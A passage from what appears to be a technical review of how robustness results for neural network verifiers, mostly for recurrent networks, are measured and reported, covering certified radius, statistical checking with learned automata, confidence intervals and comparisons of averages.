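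Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the metric for randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. The more consistent the labels are, the larger the certified radius. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on data with two equally common labels. One always gives the same label, so it is wrong half the time. The other gives the correct label on 90 percent of the noisy copies of every input.

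| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | 90 percent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier always ranks higher. Sun and colleagues also reached the highest average radius yet reported on CIFAR10 with a training method that discards hard images and focuses on easy ones. Their experiments use image classifiers, but a constant recurrent network would also have an unlimited radius. The mean radii that Ko and colleagues report for recurrent networks should therefore be reported with accuracy.

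None of these measures gives the probability that random noise causes an error. In the earlier four-input example, the counterexamples filled 1/6,144 of the perturbation set. A network with that many counterexamples at each of 25 sequences would have an average robustness of 0. An adversary could make it fail at every sequence, but uniform random noise would cause a failure only about once in 6,000 trials. Another network might be robust at 24 sequences and fail on half the permitted perturbations of the last. Its average robustness would be 0.96, but under the same noise it would fail in 2 percent of trials, far more often than the first network.

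### Statistical checking with a learned automaton

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a proof. Their recurrent networks accept or reject strings of symbols, and a finite automaton specifies which strings a network may accept. The method repeats three steps:

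1. A learning algorithm runs the network on selected strings and builds a small automaton that imitates it.
2. A model checker compares this automaton with the specification exactly. If the automaton accepts a forbidden string, the method runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the string is a genuine counterexample. Otherwise the learning algorithm corrects the automaton.
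3. If the automaton accepts no forbidden string, the method draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such string goes back to the learning algorithm. If there is none, the method reports that the property holds.

A positive report means, with confidence 1 − γ, that the network wrongly accepts a random string with probability below η. If the true probability were η or more, n random strings would all pass with probability at most (1 − η)^n. For η = γ = 0.01, a single round therefore needs about 460 strings. Later rounds need more, because each repetition gives another chance to pass by luck.

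The guarantee depends on how the strings are drawn. By default, every symbol is equally likely and the string has a fixed probability of ending at each position. Strings that are common in practice may be very rare under this distribution.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network robust around a given string if a random string has a probability below η of being both a permitted alteration of the given string and misclassified. Some of their tests use strings of at least 50 symbols from a two-letter alphabet and allow up to five substitutions. A 50-symbol string has about 2.4 million such alterations, but a random string has at most a two-in-a-billion chance of being one of them. A network that misclassified every alteration would therefore still satisfy the definition with η = 0.01.

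The two purely statistical methods in the comparison avoid this problem by drawing their samples from the permitted alterations. If the draws are uniform, a pass at η = 0.01 means that fewer than 1 percent of the alterations fail. More than 23,000 alterations could still fail, and a single failure would make the network not robust in the sense used for average robustness.

The method is more useful for finding errors. On 138 specifications for 30 networks, it found errors in 109 cases, averaging 21 seconds. Random testing found errors in 122 cases, averaging 92 seconds, so the learned automaton missed errors in at least 13 cases. The method's counterexamples averaged 11 symbols, compared with 111 for random testing. In 81 of the 109 cases, the automaton also revealed a section of the counterexample that could be repeated to produce many more counterexamples.

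### From the tested sequences to others

Average robustness is a fact about the N tested sequences. Using it to predict the result at new sequences introduces sampling error, even if every verdict is exact. If the sequences are independent random draws from the population of interest, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the population's average is

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), where z = 1.96

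and p is the observed share. For 20 robust sequences out of 25, the interval runs from 0.61 to 0.91. For 800 out of 1,000, it runs from 0.77 to 0.82.

Unknown verdicts widen the range further. For N_{8,0} at T = 20, the Wilson interval for the 17 proofs starts at 0.48, and the results don't rule out an average of 1. Even if the 25 inputs were a random sample of real use, the results would be compatible with any population average from about 0.48 to 1.

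Jacoby and colleagues used random, constant inputs, so a confidence interval could at best describe other inputs of that kind. Ryou and colleagues used real recordings, but their spoken-digit dataset contains only six speakers. A hundred recordings from six people give much less information about a new speaker than a hundred recordings from a hundred people would. Lin and Hong took the first 50 samples of each dataset and acknowledge that larger random or stratified test sets with confidence intervals would be better.

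The studies also differ in whether they include misclassified inputs. Lin and Hong keep them, while Ryou and colleagues test only inputs that the network classifies correctly. For a filtered test, the certified accuracy on the whole dataset is approximately

accuracy × share certified among the correctly classified inputs

At −100 dB, the network classifies 80 percent of the spoken commands correctly, and 46 percent of those are certified robust, so the certified accuracy is about 37 percent. The share of all commands with a robust label, right or wrong, might be higher, because some misclassified commands may be robust too. Jacoby and colleagues' random points have no correct speaker, so the distinction between right and wrong labels doesn't apply to them.

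### One ε and one mean

Average robustness cannot rise as ε grows, but the certified share of sequences can fall much faster than the share that is truly robust. On the two-layer digit network of Ryou and colleagues, the share certified with single planes fell by 34 percentage points between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.013. Mixed planes still certified 89 percent at 0.013, so the true share fell by at most 11 points, and most of the 34-point drop came from the verifier's imprecision. Plotting the certified share over several values of ε, with attack results as an upper bound, makes such effects visible.

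A mean also gives every sequence the same weight. Suppose a monitoring network is tested on 950 sequences of normal operation and 50 that should trigger an alarm. If it is robust on all the normal sequences and none of the alarm sequences, its average robustness is 0.95, even though a small disturbance can suppress the alarm on any of the 50. Reporting the two groups separately reveals the problem. If some failures are more serious than others, a weighted average can reflect that, but the user has to choose the weights before seeing the results. If the network must never fail on a particular sequence, such as a recorded emergency, the verdict for that sequence matters more than any average.

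### Comparing two averages

Two averages are comparable only if they measure the same quantity on the same kind of data. The next table lists the information a reader needs to check this, with the entries for N_{8,0}.

| Information | N_{8,0} at T = 20 |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 17 robust, 0 not robust, 8 unknown |
| Verifier and effort | Relaxed stars, factor 0, about 11 seconds |
| Sequences | 25 random points, each constant over time |
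| Filtering and accuracy | No filter; the points have no correct label |
| Perturbation | Up to 0.01 in each of 40 features at every step |
| Requirement | Top label stays ahead of all 19 rivals at step 20 |

Individual verdicts are also worth publishing because they allow a paired comparison. On the small network, the average rose from 0.64 at 10 steps to 0.76 at 15, but only three inputs changed, all to robust. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the rise is weak evidence about other inputs. Between 15 and 20 steps, six inputs changed from robust to not robust and none changed back. Under the same assumption, all six would go the same way only about 3 percent of the time. Tran and colleagues give only the number of proofs for the six larger networks, so readers cannot make this comparison there.
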